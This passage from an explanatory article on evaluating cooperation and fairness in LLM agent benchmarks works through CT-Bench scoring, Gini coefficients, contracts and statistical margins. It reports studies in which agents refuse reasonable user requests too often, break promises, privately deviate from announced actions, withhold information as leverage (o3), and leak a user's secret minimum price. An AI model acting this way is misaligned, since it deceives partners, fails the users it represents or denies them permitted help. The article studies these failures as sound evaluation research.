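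With the Gini coefficient rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the equality score becomes 1 − 2G = 2m/(M + m). Multiplying it by efficiency gives m, the smaller reward, so the product depends only on the player who did worse. The table applies both scores to the five outcomes and adds Nash's product of gains.

| Rewards | Mean × (1 − G) | Mean × (1 − 2G) | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 0) | 17.5 | 0 | 0 |
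| (70, 70) | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| (75, 65) | 67.5 | 65 | 325 |
| (105, 35) | 52.5 | 35 | 1,225 |
| (85, 35) | 47.5 | 35 | 525 |

Both equality-based scores rank (70, 70) first, even though P-Red gains nothing there, because neither includes the baselines. The product of gains ranks it last, tied with no deal. Each score also has its own weakness. With the ordinary coefficient, (140, 0) scores 35, the same as (35, 35), so the pair gets substantial credit even when one player takes everything. With the rescaled coefficient, the 20 wasted points in (85, 35) don't affect the score. The product of gains ranks that wasteful game above (75, 65), where P-Red's gain of only 5 makes the product small.

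*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) ranks 20 language models as allocators by multiplying efficiency by fairness. Each model handed out tasks, one at a time, to 12 smaller models of varying ability. Efficiency was the number of tasks solved relative to the cost of the answers. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient received, because the paper treats each task as a job opportunity. The formulas above don't apply directly to the leaderboard, since its Gini coefficient measures inequality in tasks rather than rewards.

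Shi and colleagues multiplied fairness by efficiency so that a model couldn't score highly by maximising one at the complete expense of the other. Their comparison with simple rules shows the limits of that protection. A rule that favoured the most cost-effective recipients had a fairness of only 0.250, against 0.594 for the top-ranked model, DeepSeek-V3-0324. But the rule's efficiency was 122.19 against the model's 53.89, so it scored 31.24 against 30.13, ahead of all 20 language models. A nearly opposite rule, which gave each task to whoever had received the fewest, scored even higher at 36.46, with a fairness of 0.959 and an efficiency of 38.90.

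This happens because a product changes in proportion to each of its factors, so doubling efficiency makes up for halving fairness. Efficiency has no fixed upper limit here, while fairness can't fall below 1/12 even if one recipient gets every task. This kind of leaderboard rewards a large proportional increase in either factor, even if the two remain unbalanced.

Readers who see only a stable score can also miss a large change in behaviour. When Shi and colleagues' instructions offered a reward for equal distribution, Hunyuan-TurboS became much fairer (by 0.17) and much less efficient (by 21.25, from 69.46), but its score fell by only 0.42.

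### What happens when the points change

Changing the scoring rule can change some of these measures even if the players make the same moves. Suppose each point P-Blue earns now counts double. The even swap becomes (70, 140) and the equal-gains deal becomes (105, 70). The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.17 for the even swap and falls from 0.25 to 0.10 for the equal-gains deal, so their order reverses. The CT-Bench formula now gives a maximum of 70 + 140 = 210, so the equal-gains deal's normalised joint reward falls from 1.00 to 175/210 = 0.83.

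The baseline test gives the same results as before, because P-Red's reward hasn't changed and P-Blue's is still above 0 in both. Nash's solution is still the trade of eight blue chips for one red, since every product of gains has doubled. But the gains from that trade are now 35 and 70, so requiring equal gains would lead to a different deal. The two rules give the same deal only when the players' points have the same value.

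Giving both players the same bonus lowers the Gini coefficient of any unequal game and can also raise normalised joint reward. If each player gets 100 extra points, the wasteful game becomes (185, 135), and its normalised joint reward rises from 0.86 to 320/340 = 0.94. The baselines also rise by 100, so the gains over them stay the same. The table gives the general results for multiplying rewards by a positive factor or adding a positive number to them, with the maximum and the baselines recalculated each time.

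| Measure | Multiply both players' points by the same factor | Multiply one player's points | Add the same number to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised joint reward | No change | Can change | Moves closer to 1 unless already 1 |
| Gini coefficient | No change | Can change | Falls unless already 0 |
| Both-beat-baseline test | No change | No change | No change |
| Share of the available gain | No change | Can change | No change |
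| Deal with the largest product of gains | No change | No change | No change |
| Deal with equal gains | No change | Can change | No change |
| Mean reward × (1 − G) | Multiplied by the factor | Can change | Rises by that number |

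## Averaging over many games and reading a results table

A benchmark reports averages over many games, and the three measures behave differently in an average than on a single board. In CT-Bench, Wyse and colleagues had six language models each play a copy of itself on the same 80 boards. Each model played each board once per contract condition, except GPT-4.1, which played each board five times in Pay-for-Partner mode.

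The table gives the results for Pay-for-Partner games without contracts, averaged over all 80 boards. The last column is normalised joint reward minus Both Finished, the share of games in which both players reached the goal. This column is not in the paper.

| Model | Normalised joint reward | Gini coefficient | Both Finished | Joint reward minus Both Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Maverick | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
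| Haiku-4.5 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| LLaMA Scout | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

LLaMA Maverick had the highest total reward and the most equal rewards, but no model passed the both-beat-baseline test on any Asymmetric board. The bottom of the table is harder to interpret because Qwen-3-30B had by far the lowest total, yet its Gini coefficient makes it look slightly fairer than GPT-4.1.

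### Why the Gini column nearly repeats the others

The Gini coefficient and the last column almost match in every row because nearly every game ended in one of three ways.

| Ending | Normalised joint reward | Both Finished | Difference | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players reach the goal | About 1 | 1 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Only one does | About 0.5 | 0 | About 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Neither does | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined (0/0) |

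When at least one player finishes, the difference is about equal to the Gini coefficient. When neither finishes, the difference is 0, so the averages can match only if these games also count as 0 in the average Gini coefficient. Wyse and colleagues do not state how they handled them, but we can infer it from Qwen-3-30B's results. Both players finished in 26% of its games. Exactly one finished in about 2 × (0.52 − 0.26) = 52%, which leaves 22% in which neither did. There are three obvious ways to treat that 22%:

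- Scoring these games 0 gives an average of 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26.
- Dropping them gives 0.26/0.78 = 0.33.
- Scoring them 0.5, the worst possible value, gives 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.37.

The published figure is 0.26, so double failures almost certainly counted as perfectly equal.

The two figures do not match exactly. When both players finish, detours lower the total and uneven rewards raise the Gini coefficient, so the coefficient is usually a little higher than the difference. A lone finisher can also end with more or less than 70 points. These effects are small on average. CT-Bench reports results for six models under four contract conditions and two modes of exchange, and the two figures differ by at most 0.05 in all 48 combinations.

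The average Gini coefficient in CT-Bench is therefore close to half the share of games in which exactly one player finished. It depends little on how the players divided the points when both finished. A game that ends (80, 60) has a Gini coefficient of only 0.07, compared with 0.5 for a game in which only one player finished.

GPT-4.1 had almost no games in which both players failed, while Qwen-3-30B had many. Each of these games lowered Qwen-3-30B's average Gini coefficient as much as an even split of 140 points would have. If we drop the double failures, GPT-4.1's average stays at about 0.28 and Qwen-3-30B's rises to 0.33, so GPT-4.1 looks fairer.

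Another solution is to weight each game's Gini coefficient by its joint reward. This is the same as adding up the gaps between the players' rewards over all games and dividing by twice the sum of all rewards. Games that end (0, 0) then have no weight, and the formula works as long as a player scored in at least one game. The weighted coefficient, estimated from the three endings above, is about 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.25 for Qwen-3-30B.

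### The score for ignoring each other

We can also compute the table row for two competent players who never interact. Their normalised joint reward would be 1 on the 20 Independent boards, 0 on the 20 Mutually Dependent boards and 0.5 on the 40 Asymmetric boards, which averages to 0.50. Both players would finish on 25% of boards. If boards where neither player finishes are given a Gini coefficient of 0, the average Gini coefficient would be 40 × 0.5/80 = 0.25.

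Qwen-3-30B's results (0.52, 0.26 and 0.26) are nearly the same as the no-interaction baseline. Its agents made agreements but broke most of them, and did about as well as they could have by walking to the goal whenever they had the chips. Their gain from interaction was close to zero. Without a no-interaction row in the results table, a reader might take the normalised joint reward of 0.52 to mean that the pair was halfway to full cooperation.

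### How contracts changed the results

The next table averages over all six models. The pass rate is the share of games on Asymmetric boards that passed the both-beat-baseline test.

| Contract | Pay-for-Partner: joint reward | Gini | Pass rate | Direct trading: joint reward | Gini | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0% | 0.81 | 0.18 | 20% |
| Prog-Points | 0.78 | 0.17 | 10% | 0.82 | 0.17 | 26% |
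| Prog-Trading | 0.89 | 0.12 | 6% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 17% |
| NL-Trading | 0.75 | 0.21 | 9% | 0.73 | 0.21 | 13% |

In Pay-for-Partner mode, Prog-Trading contracts, in which a program enforces who pays for which tile, raised normalised joint reward the most, from 0.77 to 0.89. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.18 to 0.12. Both players finished in 79% of games, up from 60%, and exactly one finished in 20%, down from about 34%.

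Yet only 6% of Asymmetric games passed the baseline test. The gains on those boards went mainly to P-Blue, the weaker player, and the contracts changed very little for an agent acting for P-Red's user. A reader who looked only at the total and the Gini coefficient would still conclude that these contracts solved most of the problem.

Prog-Points contracts, in which players promise each other points for finishing, had almost the opposite effect. They barely changed the total, but 10% of Asymmetric games passed the test. A payment in points can reward P-Red for helping without requiring it to find a new route.

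The difference between 10% and 6% may be due to chance. The published 95% intervals, 6% to 14% and 3% to 9%, overlap, but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is statistically significant. If the two results are independent, the difference is 4 percentage points, plus or minus √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the data are consistent with no difference.

NL-Trading contracts, which stay in the players' own words, led to the lowest total in both modes. The problem was clearest on Mutually Dependent boards in Pay-for-Partner mode, where both players finished in 46% of games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with Prog-Trading. The NL-Trading contracts covered about as many tiles as the Prog-Trading ones, roughly 2.6 per game, but the two players needed four chips from each other in total, so they still had to make further agreements during the game.

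Agents proposed only 1.4 such agreements per game under NL-Trading contracts, compared with 3.0 under Prog-Trading. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract as the reason 94% of the time under NL-Trading, compared with 74% under Prog-Trading. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the agents relied too heavily on contracts that didn't cover everything they needed.

In direct trading, 20% of Asymmetric games passed the test without any contract, twice the highest rate in Pay-for-Partner mode. Direct trading lets P-Red gain from a favourable swap and still walk its usual route, which is impossible in Pay-for-Partner mode without a points contract. The pass rate therefore depends on both how well the agents bargain and how easily the rules let the stronger player get something in return. Prog-Trading contracts raised the total by 0.03 in direct trading, compared with 0.12 in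 Pay-for-Partner mode.

The averages over models also hide large differences. In Pay-for-Partner mode, Prog-Trading contracts raised normalised joint reward by 0.30 for Qwen-3-30B, 0.24 for Qwen-3-235B and 0.16 for GPT-4.1. For the other three models, the change was between −0.01 and +0.02. LLaMA Maverick and Haiku-4.5 already scored above 0.90 and had little room to improve, but LLaMA Scout scored 0.84 without a contract and 0.83 with one.

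### Separate averages for each type of board

The average over all boards depends on how many boards of each type the benchmark includes, so it doesn't describe boards in general. Wyse and colleagues chose 20, 20 and 40 boards of the three types for CT-Bench, and two players who ignore each other score 0.50 on that mix. If half the boards were Independent and a quarter were of each of the other two types, the same behaviour would score 0.63.

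Splitting the results by board type can also change how we interpret them. For three models, Wyse and colleagues report the average self-play score per player on Mutually Dependent boards. Doubling this score and dividing by 140 gives the normalised joint reward. If we also assume that each model's normalised joint reward was about 1 on Independent boards, we can use the overall average to estimate it on Asymmetric boards. For GPT-4.1 without contracts, the estimate is (80 × 0.72 − 20 × 1 − 20 × 0.87)/40 ≈ 0.51.

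| Model | Mutually Dependent: no contract | Prog-Trading | Asymmetric (estimated): no contract | Prog-Trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Haiku-4.5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Without a contract, GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B did equally badly on Asymmetric boards, where P-Blue almost always finished with nothing. The whole difference between them comes from Mutually Dependent boards, where GPT-4.1 captured most of the possible total and Qwen-3-30B captured almost none. GPT-4.1 cooperated well when both players needed help but hardly at all when only one did, so the overall figures of 0.72 and 0.52 don't reflect a moderate difference in general ability to cooperate.

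Haiku-4.5's overall average rose only from 0.91 to 0.93 with Prog-Trading contracts. By this estimate, it did better on Asymmetric boards and worse on Mutually Dependent ones, so the contracts may have had opposite effects that nearly cancelled out. But the decline on Mutually Dependent boards amounts to only one or two failed games out of 20 and could be due to chance.

A similar problem arises when the maximum joint reward varies between boards. Suppose a pair scores 10 out of 10 on one board and 50 out of 100 on another. The average of the two ratios is 0.75, but the pair earned only 60 of 110 possible points, or 0.55. The average counts both boards equally, while the ratio of total points gives more weight to the board with the higher maximum. In CT-Bench the two methods agree, because the maximum is 140 on every board.

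### The average Gini coefficient and the Gini coefficient of totals

Suppose two players' first game ends with scores of (70, 0) and their second with (0, 70). Each game has a Gini coefficient of 0.5, so the average is 0.5. But both players have 70 points in total, so the Gini coefficient of the totals is 0.

Researchers who train agents for several stakeholders make the same distinction. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods. The first scores each run and then averages the scores, while the second averages the rewards and then scores the result. According to the paper, researchers generally prefer the first when a single run matters most, and the second when the agents act many times and rewards accumulate. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that only the second method can properly guarantee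 fair treatment.

When the same two players meet repeatedly, the Gini coefficient of their total rewards is often the more relevant measure, because a player who gives way in one game can benefit in a later one. When the agents represent different users in each game, the average of the per-game Gini coefficients is better, because a user who gets nothing doesn't benefit from another user's success in a different game. CT-Bench consists of one-off games, so the per-game average suits it.

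Totals also depend on who plays which role. P-Red always has the stronger position on Asymmetric boards, so adding up each player's rewards over those boards preserves the inequality. If the stronger position alternated between the players, two agents that never helped each other would have equal totals and a Gini coefficient of 0.

The Gini coefficient of the total rewards is never larger than the reward-weighted average described earlier, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out when we add up the rewards first. The two are equal if the same player is ahead in every unequal game. Reporting both shows how much of the inequality evened out over time.

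Neither figure describes the order of the games, so both can hide a failure to take turns. Five games that end (70, 0) followed by five that end (0, 70) give the same results as ten games in which the players alternate. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 2 to 10 agents to compete repeatedly for a single prize that was best shared by taking turns. Conventional scores for the fairness of rewards often exceeded 0.9, yet the trained agents did worse than agents acting at random on all six of the paper's measures of turn-taking.

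### Comparing conditions on the same boards

Some boards are harder than others, so comparing two conditions on the same boards removes much of the variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference between two models' scores on each question and then calculating the uncertainty of the average difference. The method works equally well for comparing one model with and without a contract.

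In direct trading, for example, GPT-4.1 had a normalised joint reward of 0.77 ± 0.06 without a contract and 0.83 ± 0.06 with Prog-Trading. Both conditions used the same boards, so the margin on the difference of 0.06 depends on how strongly the scores are correlated between conditions. If they were uncorrelated, the margin would be √(0.06² + 0.06²) = 0.08, which is too wide to show an effect. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce it to 0.04, and the improvement would be clear. Wyse and colleagues do not report these correlations, so readers cannot calculate the margin from the published averages.

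The two conditions' averages are comparable only if they cover the same boards. Games that end (0, 0) usually fall on different boards in the two conditions, so dropping them from the average Gini coefficient makes the two averages cover different boards. A researcher who drops them should compare the coefficient only on boards where at least one agent scored in each condition, and report how many boards remain.

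### When no game passes

Wyse and colleagues report 0.00 ± 0.00 for every model in the baseline test without contracts in Pay-for-Partner mode. The ± 0.00 is a result of the formula and does not mean the true proportion is certain to be 0. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p observed in n games is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which has no width when p is 0.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out this problem and recommends the *Wilson interval* or a Bayesian interval for small evaluations. When no game passes, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.96. For 40 boards with one game each, the upper limit is 3.84/43.84 = 8.8%. A Bayesian interval that starts with all pass rates equally likely has an upper limit of 8.6%. An agent that passes 9% of the time would fail 40 games in a row about 2% of the time.

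GPT-4.1 failed in all 200 of its games on these boards. If the games were independent, the upper limit on its success rate would be 1.9%. But five games on the same board tend to end the same way, so the limit is between 1.9% and 8.8%.

The usual formula also gives poor intervals for other low rates. LLaMA Maverick's pass rate with Prog-Trading contracts appears as 0.05 ± 0.07, which includes impossible negative values. The Wilson interval for 2 passes on 40 boards is 1% to 17%. With Prog-Points contracts, it passed on 20% of boards, and the interval for 8 out of 40 is 10% to 35%. That interval doesn't overlap with the one for 0 out of 40, so the points contracts very probably helped this model.

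### More boards or more runs

Two kinds of chance affect an average over boards. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them *prediction noise*, the variation in a model's responses to the same question, and *data noise*, the variation that comes from using one set of questions out of many possible ones. Repeated runs on the same boards reduce only prediction noise.

Wyse and colleagues used GPT-4.1's repeated games to measure both kinds of variation. The standard deviation of normalised joint reward was 0.094 between runs on the same board and 0.209 between boards, 2.2 times as large. The margin of error around GPT-4.1's average therefore depends on what the average is meant to describe.

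| Question | Variance of the average | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| How would GPT-4.1 score if all 400 games were independent? | (0.209² + 0.094²)/400 | ± 0.02 |
| How would it score on 80 new boards of the same kind? | (0.209² + 0.094²/5)/80 | ± 0.05 |
| How would it score if it replayed these 80 boards? | 0.094²/400 | ± 0.01 |

GPT-4.1's published margin is ± 0.02, which fits treating all 400 games as independent. The other models' margins run from 0.03 to 0.08, so GPT-4.1's result looks 1.5 to 4 times as precise, mostly because it played each board five times.

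Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found the same pattern when 16 models each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Treating all runs as independent gave intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same problems.

Zhou and colleagues also give a formula in which repeating runs on the same boards reduces the variance of the average by a factor of at most 1 + (within-board variance)/(between-board variance). For GPT-4.1 this is 1 + 0.094²/0.209² = 1.20, so unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new boards by only 9%. Five runs per board narrow it by 7%, while playing twice as many boards once each would narrow it by 29%.

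These figures may understate the value of repeated runs. Both Finished is a yes-or-no result, so its variance over all games must equal p(1 − p), which averages 0.23 over the four contract conditions. The squares of the published spreads for that measure add up to only 0.407² + 0.180² = 0.20. If the remaining variance comes from differences between runs on the same board, unlimited runs would narrow the interval for Both Finished by about 15%, still much less than doubling the number of boards would.

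For a fixed number of games, new boards are never worse than repeated runs, because doubling the number of boards halves both parts of the variance, while doubling the runs per board halves only the within-board part. Repeated runs make more sense when new test items are hard to produce, but CT-Bench boards take almost no effort to make, since a program can generate every arrangement. A few repeated runs are still worthwhile because they are the only way to measure the within-board spread, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three.

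New boards also have to pose different strategic problems. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a language model on sets of 100 maths problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 when they were ten variants each of ten templates. In CT-Bench, reflecting a board across the diagonal from start to goal changes its coordinates but not the strategic problem. Adding reflected boards would double the number of games but add much less information than the same number of distinct boards would.

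Fixing the mix of board types has the opposite effect and makes the usual interval too wide. Two players who always ignore each other would score exactly 0.50 on any set of 80 boards with the CT-Bench mix, but the usual formula would give 0.50 ± 0.08 because it counts differences between board types as random variation. The published margin for Qwen-3-30B, whose games ended much like those of such a pair, is also ± 0.08. Qiu found the same effect in another set of maths problems, where 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels was fixed, but only 58% of the time when it varied between samples.

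The solution is to calculate the variance of the average separately for each type of board, then add the results, weighting each by the square of that type's share of the boards. With the CT-Bench mix, the variance of the overall average is 1/16 of the variance for Independent boards, plus 1/16 of that for Mutually Dependent boards, plus 1/4 of that for Asymmetric boards.

Playing more boards doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows in simulations that ordinary confidence intervals become less reliable as the number of test items grows, because they keep shrinking while the variation caused by the choice of prompt and judge model stays the same. CT-Bench uses prompts that tell every agent to be selfish, and it uses one judge model throughout. Thousands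 of boards would give very precise averages for those instructions and that judge, but researchers would still have to vary both to learn whether the ranking of models or contracts depends on them.

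## Telling a failure to cooperate from a failure to play well

A CT-Bench game on a Mutually Dependent board can end (0, 0) for several reasons. One agent may have refused a good deal, or accepted it and then broken its promise. Both may have wanted to trade but misread the board. The three measures have the same values in every case. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the reason is unclear when a model fails to cooperate in a game of pure common interest, where an agent has nothing to gain by refusing.

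One contract negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1 shows how a mistake can look like selfishness. P-Blue rejected the first offer because it believed it could reach the goal alone by a longer route. No such route exists on a Mutually Dependent board, but P-Red agreed that P-Blue didn't strictly need its help. P-Blue had also mistaken the green goal tile for a red one. The agents eventually reached a deal, but if they had given up before then, their scores would have looked like those of two stubborn bargainers, although the real problem was that both had misread the board.

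Four checks can help find the cause: having an agent play alone, counting promises and trades, automating one side, and changing the partner or role.

### Boards that need no help

A model that scores much less than 70 on an Independent board has trouble with the rules or the route, and its low scores on other boards may have the same cause. P-Red's games on Asymmetric boards are a second solo test, because P-Red doesn't need help there either.

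The models in CT-Bench generally pass the test of playing well on Independent boards. Joint reward there was high under every type of contract, and even Qwen-3-30B did about as well overall as two competent players who ignore each other. But the test is easy because Wyse and colleagues give each agent a best route. Passing shows only that a model can follow a route, and the model may still be unable to work out which chips to ask for.

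*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) separates skill at cooperating from skill at the task by testing 32 models on small mazes in three ways. A model first solved a maze alone with the full map. It then worked alone from two copies of the map, each with about half the squares hidden. Finally, two copies of the model each received one of the incomplete maps and had to agree on every move. Splitting the map lowered the scores of about a third of the models, while working with a partner lowered the scores of nearly all. Because the partners had the same goal, selfishness can't explain the drop. In one failed game, one agent gave coordinates as row and column, and the other read them as column and row.

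A similar step in CT-Bench would have one model control both players and try to maximise their joint reward. If it still failed on Mutually Dependent boards, the cause would be a lack of skill at finding the right trades rather than a failure to cooperate.

Solo results also show when an agent is right not to involve its partner. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), a model and a person shared a maze, and the model decided who should move. Models that could reliably solve the maze alone almost always made the move themselves when the person had no advantage. When the person's route was shorter, they involved the person in roughly 80% of their first decisions. A low rate of involvement was therefore often sensible. Likewise, an agent that refuses every trade on an Independent board is playing correctly.

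### Promises and trades

If a model plays well alone, the next step is to measure how often it fails to cooperate with a partner. For Pay-for-Partner mode, Wyse and colleagues report a *defection rate*, the share of moves that a player promised to pay for but didn't when its partner tried to make them. Without contracts, this rate ranged from 1% for Haiku-4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

The defection rate doesn't predict joint reward well. LLaMA Scout broke 53% of its promises and had a normalised joint reward of 0.84, while GPT-4.1 broke only 23% and scored 0.72. The rate doesn't measure how many promises the agents made or whether they found another way to the goal after a refusal.

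A broken promise does not prove that an agent meant to deceive, either. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, gave nine models a publicly announced action in a one-shot game and let them choose a different one in private. The models did so in 56.6% of cases, and most of them usually showed no awareness in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the researchers chose the announcements, so the models may not have regarded them as commitments.

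Counting proposals separately from acceptances can distinguish an agent that refuses deals from one that never proposes any. For example, on Mutually Dependent boards in Pay-for-Partner mode, agents proposed fewer than half as many further agreements with NL-Trading contracts as with Prog-Trading ones. They accepted about half of the proposals in both cases, so they reached fewer further agreements with NL-Trading because they proposed fewer.

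An agent can propose deals often and still propose poor ones. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what their negotiating partners wanted. The agents described these preferences accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals. They often offered what the partner valued without securing something valuable in return. These agents were willing to deal and understood their partners, but they bargained badly.

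### Bad trades and the user's interest

The two LLaMA models scored well on total reward and equality, but they made by far the most "bad" trades, which bring no benefit to a player who could finish alone. Wyse and colleagues call this behavior overly pro-social, given that the models were instructed to be selfish.

Part of the difference may reflect how much these models trade. When both players on an Independent board take the shortest route, an even swap benefits neither of them, and any other trade leaves one of them with fewer points. Every such trade is therefore bad for at least one player, so a model that trades often in self-play will have a high count of them. In direct trading without contracts, the average trade volume was 4.74 for LLaMA Maverick and 3.96 for LLaMA Scout, compared with 1.40 to 2.12 for the other four models.

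Whether a bad trade is cooperative depends on what it does for the partner. On an Asymmetric board, an even swap can get P-Blue to the goal without hurting P-Red, while giving red chips away helps P-Blue but hurts P-Red. An even swap on an Independent board helps nobody. Reporting these cases separately would show how much of the LLaMA models' behaviour was generosity and how much was pointless trading.

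An agent that is generous to the other side can serve its own user poorly. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) study agents that represent one person while talking to another. In their example, an agent selling a used car reveals the owner's secret minimum of $12,000 when the buyer asks, then accepts $11,500. Li and Shi also test for the opposite fault, refusing reasonable requests from the agent's own user. Three of the 13 models they tested failed in more than half of cases, almost always by refusing too much.

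By this standard, P-Red serves its user badly when it gives away points. The even swap on an Asymmetric board is a less clear case, because P-Red's user loses nothing but the agent could have got more for the chip. Qian and colleagues warn that agents that concede too readily invite exploitation. Self-play is a weak test of this danger because the partner concedes just as readily.

A company that runs both agents and cares only about their joint reward could reasonably prefer LLaMA Maverick to GPT-4.1. But a user who sends one agent to bargain with a stranger needs to know how it does against other models.

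### Selfish and cooperative instructions

Wyse and colleagues told every agent to be selfish, so an agent that refused to help might have been following that instruction rather than showing the model's usual behaviour. Repeating the games with an instruction to cooperate would test this, but the instruction may not have the expected effect.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play copies of themselves in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's instructions included either "You are selfish" or "You are cooperative". They also multiplied all the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which doesn't change the best strategy. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more with the selfish instruction than with the cooperative one. At larger scales, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated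 more with the cooperative instruction.

CT-Bench includes two of these models, Haiku-4.5 and Qwen-3-235B, so we can't assume that its selfish instruction made every agent less cooperative or affected all six models equally. A fair comparison would report the three measures under both instructions and, ideally, a neutral one.

### Automating one side of the exchange

Counts of promises and trades show what agents did, but not what they could have done with a better partner. To address this, Yadav and colleagues automated part of the interaction in an environment where agents lose nothing by helping.

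Ten agents running on the same model play for 20 rounds. At the start, the agents hold different pieces of information, 100 in all. Each agent always has two tasks, each requiring four pieces. On its turn, an agent can request information, send it and submit completed tasks any number of times. Sending is free and the sender keeps its own copy, but an agent earns revenue only from the tasks it submits. Every agent is instructed to cooperate and maximise total revenue.

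The ideal policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as possible. A program that follows this policy completes 204 tasks on average. Yadav and colleagues compared eight models with it in three conditions:

- In the *baseline* condition, the agents do everything themselves.
- With *automatic requests*, the system asks for every missing piece, and the agents decide whether to send it.
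- With *automatic help*, the system answers every request truthfully, and the agents decide what to request and when to submit.

The table gives completed tasks as a share of the ideal policy's total, and the Gini coefficient of tasks per agent in the baseline condition.

| Model | Baseline | Automatic requests | Automatic help | Baseline Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 0.035 |
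| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 0.078 |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 0.075 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 0.110 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 0.133 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 0.217 |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 0.206 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 0.443 |

OpenAI's o3 did very badly without automation but almost perfectly when information was sent automatically, so it knew how to request information and submit tasks. Automating requests didn't improve its result at all, which suggests it was failing to send what others needed. Its private notes support this. In 39.3% of them, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and one called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Yadav and colleagues found no such language in the notes of Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini-2.5-Pro.

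Claude Sonnet 4 had a different, milder problem, mainly in asking for what it needed. It reached 90.7% with automatic requests, so it was sending most of what others asked for. GPT-4.1-mini stayed far below the ideal in both conditions. In the baseline, it submitted only 11% of the tasks it had all the information for, so much of its low total had nothing to do with cooperation.

A low score when requests are automatic doesn't always mean an agent is unwilling to cooperate. With automatic requests, o3-mini's score fell from 50.4% to 17.2%, though in the baseline it had answered 94.6% of requests and almost never wrote about withholding. It answered 76.5% of the automatic requests and submitted only 60.7% of the tasks it could have completed, down from 95.4%. Withholding can't explain why agents failed to submit tasks that were ready. The stream of automatic requests may have distracted them,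 creating a new problem instead of isolating an existing one. Yadav and colleagues class o3-mini as uncooperative, but these figures make that doubtful.

Another test is to change the incentives or the instructions. A $1,000 bonus for each piece of information sent, a tenth of the value of a task, raised o3's output from 34.4 tasks to 100. Spelling out the ideal policy in the instructions raised it to only 62.8. This is consistent with o3 being able to help but lacking an incentive to. Neither change had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5-mini is harder to classify. The automation results suggest that it was withholding information, but its output rose by 99% with explicit instructions and only 75% with the bonus. The original instructions may not have made it clear enough to GPT-5-mini that sending information was part of its job.

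The Gini coefficient does little to distinguish these failures. It was nearly the same for o3 (0.206) and Gemini-2.5-Flash (0.217), although o3 failed mainly at sending information and Gemini-2.5-Flash at requesting it. The highest value, 0.443 for GPT-4.1-mini, is about what chance alone would produce, so it isn't good evidence that a few agents took most of the work. GPT-4.1-mini's ten agents completed only 11.8 tasks between them. If 12 tasks fell at random on ten agents, the mean would be 1.2 tasks per agent and the average gap between two different agents would be 1.18. One in ten of the ordered pairs in the formula matches an agent with itself and has no gap, so the expected coefficient is 0.9 × 1.18/(2 × 1.2) = 0.44.

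The Gini coefficient did show one change that was not visible in the total output. When requests became automatic, Gemini-2.5-Pro's output rose to nearly the maximum, but its Gini coefficient also rose, from 0.035 to 0.090, because the extra tasks were not spread evenly.

Researchers could use the same method in CT-Bench by replacing one player with a program. A program that accepts every swap that benefits it and keeps every promise would test whether a model can propose good deals. A program that offers a mutually beneficial swap each turn would test whether the model accepts them.

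### Changing the partner and swapping roles

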